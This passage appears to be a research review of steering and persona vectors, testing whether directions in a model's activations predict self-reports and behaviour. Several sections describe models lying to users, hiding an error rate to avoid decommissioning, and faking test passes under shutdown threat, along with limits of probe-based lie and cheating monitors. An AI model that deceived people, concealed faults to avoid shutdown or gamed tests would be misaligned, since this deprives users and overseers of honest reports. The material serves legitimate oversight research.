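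All three accounts predict that the answers will disagree, so comparing answers cannot decide between them. Steering can help, because the tester adds the same vector at the same strength in both settings. In their simplest forms, the accounts make these predictions:

| Account | Direction built from self-descriptions | Direction built from task choices |
|---|---|---|
| Separate representations | Moves self-report only | Moves behaviour only |
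| One representation, read out differently | Moves both, perhaps by different amounts | Moves both, perhaps by different amounts |
| Artefact of the questions | Moves both by similar amounts | Moves both by similar amounts |

The predictions are harder to tell apart in practice. Suppose that self-report and behaviour both depend on *r*, but behaviour responds only once *r* passes a threshold. A small push would change self-report alone, just as it would if the representations were separate. A larger push should eventually change behaviour too, and a direction built from task choices should change self-report before *r* reaches the threshold. A convincing test therefore needs directions from both sources and a range of strengths. Kocielnik and colleagues designed their experiments this way.

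Adding the same vector to the activation during the questionnaire, *h*₁, and during the game, *h*₂, leaves the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ unchanged, so the model is still in a different state in each setting. Later layers are nonlinear and may respond to the added vector in one setting but not the other, so an artefact could survive steering. A result in which some directions change only self-report and others change only behaviour would be harder to explain away, because if the card game simply made the model insensitive to steering, no direction would change how it plays.

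A direction that moves both outputs is also ambiguous, since it could be the sum of two separate vectors. Researchers can test for this by removing its components along directions known to move only one output, then checking whether the remainder still moves both.

### Many vectors with the same effect

A further limit is that steering results may not single out one vector, even when they come out as hoped. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled copy, produces the same outputs for every prompt and strength. They argue that steering vectors are generally not identifiable.

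They consider the usual setting, in which a researcher can read and change the activations at one layer. They assume that the model's functions are differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that changing the activations has some effect on the output. They do not assume that the trait is independent of the prompt.

The proof uses a linear approximation. For a small strength α, adding αv to the activation changes the model's scores for the next token by about α*Jv*. Here *J* is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each token's score responds to each entry of the activation. If some vector *v*₀ satisfies *Jv*₀ = 0, then

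*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect. Any multiple of *v*₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. For example, if the output depends on only the first two of three entries, steering with (1, 2, 0) and steering with (1, 2, 50) give the same result.

But the stated assumptions do not guarantee that a nonzero *v*₀ exists. A typical *J* has about 50,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and about 4,000 columns, so it could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice it responds appreciably to only a few, 57 out of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen2.5-3B. The other directions may still have weak effects, which makes the vectors nearly equivalent at best. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, and the same *v*₀ has to work for all of them. The approximation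 also holds only for small pushes, as they acknowledge.

In their second argument, they transform the activations by an invertible matrix and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the change. This compares two different networks, so it does not give a second vector for a model with fixed weights.

With those reservations, the result matters to anyone who uses one vector both to steer and to score. The mean difference is unique once the researcher has fixed the texts, the layer and the token position, but the researcher cannot tell from the outputs how much of it has any effect. Suppose that the output does not depend on the second entry of an activation, so that (1, 0) and (1, 1) steer identically. Take one text at (1, −2) and another at (0, 2). The vector (1, 0) gives them dot products of 1 and 0, while (1, 1) gives −1 and 2, which reverses the ranking. A vector that steers successfully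 may therefore still give meaningless projections.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on both models with formality, politeness and humour. They computed each direction from 50 pairs of prompts, added a random perpendicular vector and compared the model's text with and without it. The average difference in trait scores was negligible, at 0.08 standard deviations on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama. In a later version covering five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), they again describe the scores as nearly unchanged.

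This is weak evidence for the theory. In the three-trait test, the random vector alone reached between 96% and 101% of the trait direction's score. According to the theory, most of a random vector should have no effect. The more likely explanation for the similar scores is that the trait direction barely changed the text at that strength, or that the scoring, which used word lists and features of style, barely detected the change.

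What would make a vector unique, up to its scale? Venkatesh and Kurapath list several sufficient conditions but leave a full test of them to later work:

- The traits vary independently of one another and do not follow a normal distribution.
- The true vector has only a few nonzero entries.
- Researchers observe the trait in several settings, where the confounds change and the trait's own signal does not.
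- The vectors at successive layers are related in a known way.

Self-description and conduct probably go together in most texts, so it is awkward to assume they are independent. Joshi and colleagues' method allows attributes to be correlated, provided that for any two of them, some pairs of texts change one and leave the other alone. It then looks for concept vectors that explain each difference between activations with as few changes as possible. They scored the match between recovered and true concepts on a scale where 1 is perfect. On simple word data with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, against 0.58 for a widely used sparse autoencoder, which decomposes single activations rather than differences. On sycophancy and refusal data, it scored 0.71 and 0.62 respectively, while a classifier trained with labels scored 1.00 and 0.90, so labelling the attributes is the better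 option where researchers can do it.

Using several settings works only if the confound changes between them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a version of this for a model with normally distributed data. In that model, if the spurious part has the same average in every setting, no sample size is large enough to identify the part that stays valid. Averaging ten contrast sets, each on a different subject, does not help remove the confound if all ten consist of self-descriptions to the same degree.

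### A two-by-two contrast set

The formula for the mean difference also suggests a remedy, which is to make each self-description equally common among reckless and careful conduct. Researchers can do this by collecting texts for all four combinations and averaging the activations within each:

| | Acts recklessly | Acts carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Calls itself reckless | *m*₊₊ | *m*₊₋ |
| Calls itself careful | *m*₋₊ | *m*₋₋ |

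A simple contrast uses only two of these averages and computes *m*₊₊ − *m*₋₋. The two-by-two design gives a separate direction, or main effect, for each attribute:

self-description = ½[(*m*₊₊ − *m*₋₊) + (*m*₊₋ − *m*₋₋)]

conduct = ½[(*m*₊₊ − *m*₊₋) + (*m*₋₊ − *m*₋₋)]

Each subtraction in round brackets changes one attribute and holds the other fixed. The simple contrast, *m*₊₊ − *m*₋₋, is the sum of the two main effects. If the averages are *m*₊₊ = (4, 1), *m*₊₋ = (4, 0), *m*₋₊ = (0, 1) and *m*₋₋ = (0, 0), the simple contrast is (4, 1), which has a cosine of only 0.24 with the conduct axis. The main effects are (4, 0) for self-description and (0, 1) for conduct.

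The design needs no more texts than a simple contrast does. With *N* texts spread evenly over the four cells, each main effect still compares half the texts with the other half, so the sampling noise is about the same if activations vary equally within each cell.

The effect of conduct may itself depend on self-description. If *m*₊₊ were (4, 3), reckless conduct would add (0, 3) when the speaker calls itself reckless but (0, 1) when it calls itself careful. The main effect, (0, 2), would describe neither case. Researchers can check for this by computing the interaction,

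½[(*m*₊₊ − *m*₊₋) − (*m*₋₊ − *m*₋₋)]

which is (0, 1) here and would be zero if the attributes simply added up.

The hard part is getting responses for every cell, meaning every combination of self-description and behaviour. A researcher could have the model describe itself as careful or reckless, let it play the card game and sort the transcripts by how many cards it turns over. Some combinations may be rare. Averaging within each cell before combining the averages keeps the common cells from dominating, although the averages for rare cells will be noisier. The researcher could write the missing responses by hand, but they would no longer show how the model behaves.

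Crossing two attributes also leaves every other confound in place. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality pairs contrasts a request for a professional email about quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These requests differ in formality, medium and recipient, and separating the three would take eight cells, one for each combination. In the card game, reckless play means larger numbers, so the conduct direction could still partly reflect quantity.

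The design also helps test the reply that one representation serves both description and action. The two main effects should point in nearly the same direction if that is true, and overlap little if the representations are separate. A high cosine similarity would not be conclusive, because a shared topic or format could also produce it. Researchers would still have to steer the model with each direction and check whether the self-description direction changes how it plays.

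## Studies that compare the projection with observed behaviour

A projection predicts a behaviour if the model shows more of that behaviour when the projection is higher. Psychologists call this predictive validity. *RealBehavior* (2023), which applies the standards of psychological testing to language models, measures it as the correlation between a test score and a separate record of behaviour. Convergent validity, by contrast, is agreement between two tests of the same trait. Two questionnaires can agree closely without either predicting behaviour, and several published checks on mean-difference directions establish only convergent validity.

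### What a fair comparison needs

The behavioural outcome must be measured independently of the direction. Researchers often use a language model judge to select the responses for the contrast set, then use the same judge and rubric to score the outcome. If the judge scores some other feature as the trait, that error affects both the direction and the outcome score, and raises the correlation between the projection and the score. More independent outcomes would be how much money the model gives away, whether it edits a test file, or whether it contradicts a known fact.

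The prompts must also be new. Researchers usually try several layers and keep the one that works best, so results on the prompts used to choose it are too favourable. The new prompts should cover different scenarios as well, because fifty rewordings of one scenario share its peculiarities.

The correlation should also hold among responses to the same prompt. Suppose a researcher runs a model under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation), one malicious and one helpful, and collects equally many responses under each. Under the malicious prompt, the projections average 10 and a judge's malice scores average 90. Under the helpful prompt, the averages are 0 and 10. Within each prompt, the standard deviation is 2 for projections and 10 for scores, and the two are uncorrelated. A malicious-prompt response with a projection of 13 is therefore no more malicious,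 on average, than one with a projection of 7.

Now the researcher pools all the responses. The prompt averages lie 5 on either side of the overall mean projection and 40 on either side of the overall mean score, which gives a covariance of 5 × 40 = 200. The variance of the projections is 25 + 4 = 29, and that of the scores is 1,600 + 100 = 1,700. The pooled correlation is

*r* = 200 / √(29 × 1,700) ≈ 0.90

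The pooled correlation comes entirely from the gap between the two prompts, which the researcher created by writing them. Any other quantity that differs as sharply between the prompts, such as the number of exclamation marks, would correlate with malice just as well. The relationship within each prompt barely affects the result. Even if projection and malice had a perfect negative correlation within each prompt, the pooled correlation would still be 0.81.

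The same problem affects AUROC, a common measure of detection. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the researcher labels every response with a malice score above 50 as malicious, the pooled AUROC is above 0.999. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the correlation or the AUROC separately within each prompt, much as *Representation Without Control* did with its matched pairs.

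Sometimes the differences between prompts are what a researcher wants to study, for example to learn which system prompts will make a chatbot malicious. Each prompt then counts as one observation, so two prompts can't establish a trend however many responses each one produces. The activation at the end of a prompt is the same for every response sampled from that prompt, so a projection taken there can't tell those responses apart, and only a test across many prompts can validate it.

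The projection should add information that a reader could not get from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a measure of this called the "black-to-white boost", the gain from giving a monitor a probe's scores as well as the text. In the work it describes, the boost was weak, and negative on one dataset where the visible text already settled whether the statements were true. It also notes that linear probes have separated deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.3-70B with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. However, those probes reacted partly to scenarios about deception, and the deception was visible in the transcripts.

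### Detecting a concept in a text

Projections do well when the task is to recognise what a text contains. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared 12 detection methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote responses that included the concept, and the model under test wrote ordinary responses as negatives. The test set also had harder negatives, which used a related word in another sense. The models were the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, each read at two layers.

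The table gives averages over the four combinations of model and layer. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Classifier on word counts | 0.914 | none |

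The mean difference had the highest average detection score, but its lead over the linear probe was not statistically significant, and its lead over a language model judge that read the text was only 0.013. It did much better than the judge when the concept was rare, as misconduct usually is. Wu and colleagues added texts without the concept until only about 1% contained it, and measured F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the positives with few false alarms. The mean difference scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and the judge between 0.44 and 0.50. Part of this gap may arise because the judge rated texts only from 0 to 2, which leaves little room to set a strict threshold.

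This is a real improvement over reading the text, but the outcome measured is only whether the text contains a concept. A news report about fraud, for example, contains the concept of fraud without being fraudulent. The classifier on word counts scored 0.914, so most of the detection could be done from vocabulary alone. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the mean difference, but its steering score was less than half as high.

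### Outcomes that stand in for conduct

Validation studies of persona vectors have used several outcomes other than behaviour. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) used the system prompt itself. The paper presents a tool for people who design their own chatbots with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tool projects the activation at the last token of a system prompt onto vectors for eight traits, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy, and shows the designer the results as a forecast of the chatbot's personality before they talk to it.

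To check their forecasts, Karny and colleagues had Claude Haiku write system prompts meant to express a trait at a stated level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. They did not have anyone score the chatbot's replies, which would have been the obvious check, but regressed the projections on the stated levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variance in projections for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

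Both variables in this regression come from the prompt. A prompt that asks for toxicity at level 5 will contain harsher words than one that asks for level 2, and the projection may only track those words. The result would be the same if the chatbot ignored the prompt or refused to follow it. Karny and colleagues also used these prompts to choose the layer, which somewhat inflates the percentages. They noticed that shorter prompts gave larger projections even when the meaning was the same, so the projection also depends on something other than the trait.

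They then asked 80 people to design a chatbot for emotional support and predict its traits. They concluded that participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. But they treated the projection as the correct answer, so a participant who accurately predicted the chatbot's behaviour would be counted as mistaken wherever the projection was wrong. Their platform saved every conversation, so a judge could score the conversations to measure how the chatbots behaved.

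*PERSONA* tested steering rather than projection. It added vectors for the Big Five traits and checked whether scores on the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, moved as expected. *PERSONA* cites evidence that models' self-reported traits often diverge from their behaviour, so it used GPT-4o to turn each questionnaire item into a scenario. The steered model responded to the scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses. For most traits, the correlation between steering strength and score was above 0.9.

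A response to a scenario is closer to behaviour than a rating of "I am talkative", but the model is still only writing about an imagined situation, and its answer has no consequences. The vectors also came from responses to similar questions, so the test shows that steering carries over from one set of written answers to another. In a separate check of trait expression, *PERSONA* had judges from three companies score the same steered responses. Their scores for inventiveness at the highest strength were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8. The judges agree about how the text reads, but their agreement isn't evidence of what the model would do in a task.

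*Measure what Matters* (2025) compared a six-trait self-report questionnaire with situational judgement tests, which measure a trait through responses to described situations. The two correlated at only 0.25 to 0.35, so they shared between 6% and 12% of their variance. The paper describes this as ordinary evidence of convergent validity, and it found that the situational tests predicted benchmark performance better than the questionnaire did. A projection that reproduced the questionnaire scores perfectly would therefore predict little of the variation in the situational scores, and even the situational tests do not measure actual behaviour.

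In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) replace the questionnaire with the projection. They prompt a model to show a trait and to avoid it, and a judge scores both sets of responses. They then run the model with a neutral prompt and measure how far its average activation lies along the line from the "avoid" average to the "show" average. If the judge's average score is 10 for the "avoid" responses and 90 for the "show" responses, and the neutral activation lies 30% of the way along, the model's trait score is 10 + 0.3 × 80 = 34. The judge does not score the neutral responses.

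The argument for the method is that its scores are stable. Rewording the items can change questionnaire scores a good deal, but it changes the interpolated scores much less. Stability doesn't show that the scores are accurate, however, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would be perfectly stable. The theory behind the method also assumes that a model's trait score rises roughly in proportion to movement along the persona vector, which a validation would need to show. An easy first check would be to have the judge score the neutral responses too and see whether they average 34.

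### Dread and the "evil" vector

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct compared projections with judged responses and found that the two diverged. The experimenters used the code, questions and judge (GPT-4.1-mini) from the original work on persona vectors to compute vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. At first the evil vector appeared to work. Responses steered with it had an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100. When the experimenters ran those responses through the unsteered model and averaged the activations at layer 20, the projections on the vector were far higher than those of normal responses.

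They then looked for a way to have the model describe the vector. When they asked the model about itself while steering it, its answers were partly incoherent. So they used a technique called neologism learning, in which they added a new word to the vocabulary as a single token and trained only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token in the model's input. They trained it on pairs of evil and normal responses so that the new word would make the model write like the evil ones. They could then ask the unsteered model for synonyms of the word or for an instruction that would have the same effect.

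The new word's meaning depended on how the evil responses were produced. With responses from a model prompted to be evil, the word meant roughly evil. With responses produced by steering with the evil vector, the model's explanations of the word amounted to "masochistic existential dread". The corresponding words for sycophancy and hallucination meant roughly warmth and mysticism. Responses that used the dread word had an average evil score of 80.21, and their projections on the evil vector were more than two standard deviations higher than those of the steered responses.

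A model's account of a word it has just learned is a kind of self-report, so the experimenters tested the account with ordinary prompts. They told the model to be dreadful but not evil. In one response, to a question about how to become powerful, the model called the pursuit of power "a grim mirage" and wrote at length about an uncaring universe, but it did not recommend harming anyone. The table compares the judge's scores under steering with its scores under such prompts.

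| Vector | Steered responses | Prompted responses | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 92.89 | 18.71 | Dreadful but not evil |
| Sycophancy | 89.13 | 55.37 | Warm but not sycophantic |

For both vectors, the prompted responses projected about as high as the steered ones. A monitor that relied on the projection would flag the gloomy answers as evil. Two prompts alone could not have revealed this problem, but adding a prompt that produces such answers to the invented case, with a mean projection of 10 and a mean score of 20, would lower the pooled correlation from 0.90 to about 0.53.

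For hallucination, a mystical prompt also gave high projections, but the judge's score did not fall much. The mystical character tended to correct the user's false claim and then play along with it, which the judge counted as hallucination. The experimenters thought that verdict debatable. The vector might track mysticism, or the judge might apply a loose definition of hallucination, and the result doesn't show which.

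The experimenters concluded that the evil vector is better described as a dread vector that brings out evil when nothing prevents it. Prompting for responses that were evil but not dreadful gave slightly lower projections, which they call mild evidence for this reading. It would also explain why steering works so well, since pushing the model towards dread would lead it to write villainous text, which the judge would then rate as evil.

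The experiments covered several random seeds and steering strengths but only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and a language model supplied every trait score. A single detailed prompt also produced the dreadful responses, whereas five rather plain prompts produced the evil responses used to derive the vector, and a detailed prompt may raise projections by itself. The finding that responses can have high projections but low evil scores is therefore more reliable than the exact ordering of the groups.

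A commenter on the experiment attributed the problem to the contrast set. Someone who talked like those texts, the commenter wrote, would seem "emo" or "dramatic" rather than evil, since people who do real harm mostly talk like everyone else. If that is right, the vector encodes the manner of a stage villain, because the model was playing one when it wrote the texts. A model that quietly sabotaged its user's work in a polite tone might then score low. The experiment did not test this, because it measured how evil an answer reads, not what the model does. But the projection failed even on that easier test, which used the kind of questions used to build the vector.

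### Lies on instruction and lies the model chose

Lying makes a better test case, because a judge can compare what the model says with a known fact. The lies that matter in use are those a model tells without being asked to, but many deception directions come from models prompted to lie. Glover points out in *Caught and Corrected* that such a direction may encode compliance with the instruction to lie.

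Glover therefore computed a mean-difference direction from responses that models gave without being instructed to lie. He wrote 48 scenarios in which a model learns an awkward fact and someone then asks about it directly. In one, an agent auditing itself finds that its error rate is 12.0%, and any rate over 5% would lead to its decommissioning. In another, a sales assistant learns that a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months. All four models tested lied in a substantial share of runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled about 6,900 responses as honest or deceptive by comparing them with the facts, and these labels defined the two groups used to compute the direction.

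Glover avoided the problem with pooled correlations by ranking each scenario's deceptive responses only against honest responses to the same scenario. He tested each scenario with a direction computed from the others. The AUROC was 0.84 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B, and 0.92 for both Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Response length alone gave an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68, and the results hardly changed when he removed the effect of length. A probe on the last token of the prompt performed near chance.

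This is much stronger evidence than a match with a questionnaire, because the outcome is a false or evasive statement to a user. But the projection is taken over the tokens of the answer, so it detects lies the model has already written rather than predicting them. The same grader also labelled the data used to build the direction and to test it. The projection reached 0.89 to 0.99 when combined with a separate text monitor, but Glover's post gives no figure for the monitor alone, so it is unclear how much the projection added. Glover founded the company that published the post, so an independent replication would help.

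The direction also covers less than its name implies. It was nearly the same as a direction built only from grades for concealment, with a cosine of 0.98 to 1.00 between them. The models mostly hid facts rather than inventing them, and the projection tended to miss outright false statements that concealed little.

Steering did influence what the models disclosed. When Glover added an explicit order to hide the problem, between 0% and 7% of responses were honest. Steering against deception raised that share to between 77% and 99%, while adding an instruction to answer honestly raised it to 11% at most. Steering worked at only three to nine layers per model, although the projection could detect deception at 17 to 60. On the smallest model, steering too strongly produced repetitive text about needing to "cover it".

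*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the directions for these two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every prompt stated a fact and asked a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive (instructed), and others only gave it a reason to deceive (spontaneous). Luikham computed separate directions for fabrication (stating something false) and omission. Over the response tokens, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The directions are clearly related, but a cosine of 0.52 is still an angle of about 59 degrees.

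Luikham also trained classifiers on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. A classifier trained on spontaneous lies was 98% accurate on instructed ones, where accuracy is the average of the rates for honest and deceptive responses. The best classifier trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared with 93% for a classifier trained and tested on spontaneous lies. Transfer from instructed to spontaneous lies was poor when the classifier also had to classify the type of lie, with 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions correctly identified, but 99.5% of honest responses. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels kept the classifier from relying on features of the setting.

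The contrast was larger at the last token of the prompt. The cosines there were 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission, and a classifier for spontaneous lies was right only 53% of the time. Yet directions computed at that token steered best. Adding the instructed direction for fabrication to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100. Subtracting it made 97% of the fabricated answers honest, compared with 35% for random directions, though the 97% is probably based on about 29 scenarios. So a direction can strongly influence lying even when it is computed at a token where the classifier could barely tell which responses would be lies.

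*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a detector trained mostly on instructed lies. At the threshold the paper used in practice, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper does not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. Their subtlety may explain part of the difference from Luikham's results. A fixed threshold may also miss spontaneous lies even when the detector ranks them well, if they score above honest answers but below most instructed lies.

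The overall detection rate could be high despite this failure, because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive responses in the test data for the larger model were spontaneous. A detector that caught every instructed lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would catch 96% of all lies.

### A probe that predicted cheating

Experiments with a probe for cheating show that pooled correlations can mislead and that predicting a behaviour is different from controlling it. *Emotion steering moves cheat* describes these experiments on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The model plays a coding assistant making its last attempt to pass an impossible test, under threat of shutdown. It can admit failure or fake a pass, for example by setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. The figures should be treated with more caution than most because they come from an unreviewed post that the forum LessWrong automatically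 rejected under its rule against machine-written text.

The first probes were classifiers that predicted cheating from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The data covered 17 conditions, each a combination of a cheating method and a steering setting. The probes' AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90 when a random fifth of the responses was held back for testing, but 0.49 to 0.52, which is chance level, when a whole condition was held back. Cheating rates in the main results ranged from 0% to 56% across conditions, so a probe could do well on the random split by detecting the condition and predicting its usual rate.

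The post concludes that the model does not settle on cheating before it starts to write, which may be too strong. If every response in a condition follows the same prompt with the same steering, they all share one activation at the last prompt token, so a probe at that token could not distinguish the cheating responses from the others, whatever that activation represented. The result does show that the first figure, 0.80 to 0.90, was not evidence of a general signal for cheating.

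A second probe used activations from the responses themselves. According to the post, it separated cheating responses from honest ones well when both came from the same condition. The experimenter then subtracted the probe's direction from the layer 20 activations at every token while the model wrote new responses. This barely reduced cheating. Averaged over three conditions, the cheating rate did not change when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge and fell by nine percentage points when Claude Opus 4.7 was. A single condition accounted for all of that drop.

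With 30 to 50 responses per condition, the experiment could miss an effect of 20 percentage points in any one of them. The judges also disagreed widely about what counted as cheating. In one condition, Sonnet found cheating in 80% of the unsteered responses and Opus in 33%. They agreed more closely that subtracting the probe in that condition made the model more likely to present the bypass as a normal use of existing infrastructure, by 23 points according to Sonnet and 43 according to Opus. If those labels are right, the intervention changed how the model described its cheating but barely changed how often it cheated.

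The second probe's failure at steering is less surprising because it was a trained classifier rather than a mean difference, and part of a classifier's direction may only cancel noise. The same post reports a mean-difference direction computed from 100 pairs of stories about AI agents acting with and without authorisation. Steering with it changed the cheating rate in seven of nine conditions. In the condition with the largest effect, the rate was 65% without steering, 20% with the direction subtracted and 72% with it added. Steering had no clear effect when cheating meant inserting a row into a database.

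The experimenter computed this direction from three different collections of stories. The second version had a cosine of 0.67 with the first, and the third had a cosine of 0.60. In the scenario where the experimenter compared all three, adding the direction instead of subtracting it raised cheating by 18 points with the first version and 32 points with the third. The second version was closer to the first than the third was, but it changed cheating by only 3 points, which could easily have been chance.

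## Steering experiments that measure self-report and behaviour together

Researchers first compared self-report with behaviour by prompting models and scoring their answers. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models two questionnaires written for people, one on the Big Five traits and one on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). They also gave the models tasks adapted from psychology, including the Columbia Card Task. In their sycophancy test, the model answered a moral dilemma, then received it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer.

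Studies of people predict how each trait should relate to each task. For example, agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters, 82% of its associations ran in the human direction.

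Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable or self-disciplined. Scores on the matching questionnaire scale rose sharply. But the agreeable persona had only a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, and the self-disciplined persona had no reliable effect on risk-taking in the card game.

The fault might lie with the questionnaires. Even in people, the correlation between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, therefore asked 11 models about the task at hand, with statements such as "I intend to flip cards carefully". When the questions and the task shared a conversation, the answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across three tasks, which is about as high as in people. The best Big Five trait for each task reached only 0.06 or 0.07. Moving the task to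 a fresh conversation had very different effects on the three correlations:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Across all tasks, nine of the 11 models showed no positive link between self-report and behaviour when the two were measured in separate conversations. For sycophancy, the questionnaire apparently changed the behaviour it was meant to predict. How much a model conformed after filling it in was unrelated to how much it conformed in a fresh conversation. The link was most robust for honesty, but the honesty task scores the confidence a model states in its answers, so this measure of behaviour is itself close to a self-report.

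It could also be that human trait words don't describe how models differ. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a questionnaire based on dimensions of model behaviour. It compared the answers with 2,500 samples of the models' writing, rated by 151 people and three AI judges. Self-report matched behaviour only on verbosity.

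### Putting the same intervention into both tests

A prompting study cannot hold the model's internal state fixed between the questionnaire and the task. If both are in the same conversation, the model's questionnaire answers may influence its behaviour in the task. If they are in separate conversations, the two have only the settings and perhaps a persona description in common. With steering, the researcher can keep the conversations separate and still apply the same intervention in both.

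Testing whether a direction tracks behaviour requires measuring both self-report and behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) steered models with Big Five directions and found that they shifted forced choices between self-descriptions, such as talking a lot or a little. When the prompt also described a character, that description dominated the answers. Such results show that a direction affects self-report and that context can override this effect, but they don't show whether steering changes behaviour.

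Kocielnik and colleagues measured both self-report and behaviour in their study of risk-taking, published in October 2026. They used four open chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B.

Two tasks measured behaviour. In the Columbia Card Task, the model sees how many of 32 face-down cards are loss cards, what each gain card earns and what a loss costs, and then states how many cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money earned from it is lost. The model states in advance how many pumps it would make.

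Of the two questionnaires, DOSPERT is closer in content to these tasks, since all 30 of its items concern risky activities, including gambling. The BFI-44 covers the Big Five personality traits with 44 self-descriptions that don't mention risk. Kocielnik and colleagues computed a risk score from it by adding the scores for extraversion and openness and subtracting those for the other three traits, to match the profile of people who take more risks.

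They computed directions by nine methods, which fall into four families according to what the positive and negative groups contrast:

| Family | Methods | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 2 | Orders or stated intentions to take or avoid risk in a named task |
| Own choices | 2 | Task situations in which the model itself would go far or stop early |
| Risk dispositions | 3 | Descriptions of a bold or a cautious person |
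| Big Five profiles | 2 | Personality adjectives that never mention risk |

Most of the nine are mean-difference directions. For one own-choice direction, for example, the researchers showed the model 32 card boards and calculated from its answer probabilities how many cards it would turn over on each. They subtracted the average activation over the 16 boards with the lowest counts from the average over the 16 with the highest. The other own-choice method trained a classifier on a similar split. One of the risk-disposition methods is a persona vector for boldness.

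The researchers scaled the steering strength to each model's normal variation. A strength of 1 shifts the activations at each steered layer by one standard deviation of their projections on the direction. The researchers steered every second layer in the middle of the model, once along the direction and once against it, and called the difference between the two results the swing.

They read the probability of every possible answer, rather than having the model write one out, and computed log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. If steering raises the probability of turning over more than half the deck from 50% to 80%, the odds go from 1 to 4 and the log-odds rise by 1.39. For the questionnaires, they computed the log-odds of high ratings against low ones.

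The researchers compared each direction's average swing with the swings from eight random directions, applied to the same model at the same strength. A direction passed if its average swing differed from the random average in the intended way by more than 3.5 standard deviations of the random swings. The threshold is high because eight random directions give only a rough estimate of the spread. A test against zero would have been too easy to pass, because each result averages over 20 variations in wording, steered layers and unrelated system prompts, so even a shift of a fraction of a card would have been statistically significant.

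### What each family moved

Each cell in the results combines one method, one model, and one task or questionnaire. The five methods that describe a person give 40 behaviour cells (five methods, four models, two tasks) and 40 self-report cells. The researchers built task instructions and own choices separately for each task and scored the behaviour of each on the task it came from. The table gives median effects, in standard deviations of the random swings.

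| Family | Behaviour: cells passed | Behaviour: effect | Self-report: cells passed | Self-report: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dispositions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 0.7 and 0.4 | 31 of 40 | 6.6 and 8.9 |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Weak and inconsistent | 1.8 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |

Steering with directions derived from descriptions of a bold person made the models describe themselves as bolder but did not change how they played. Directions derived from the models' own choices changed their play but not their self-descriptions, so the models' play was not simply insensitive to steering.

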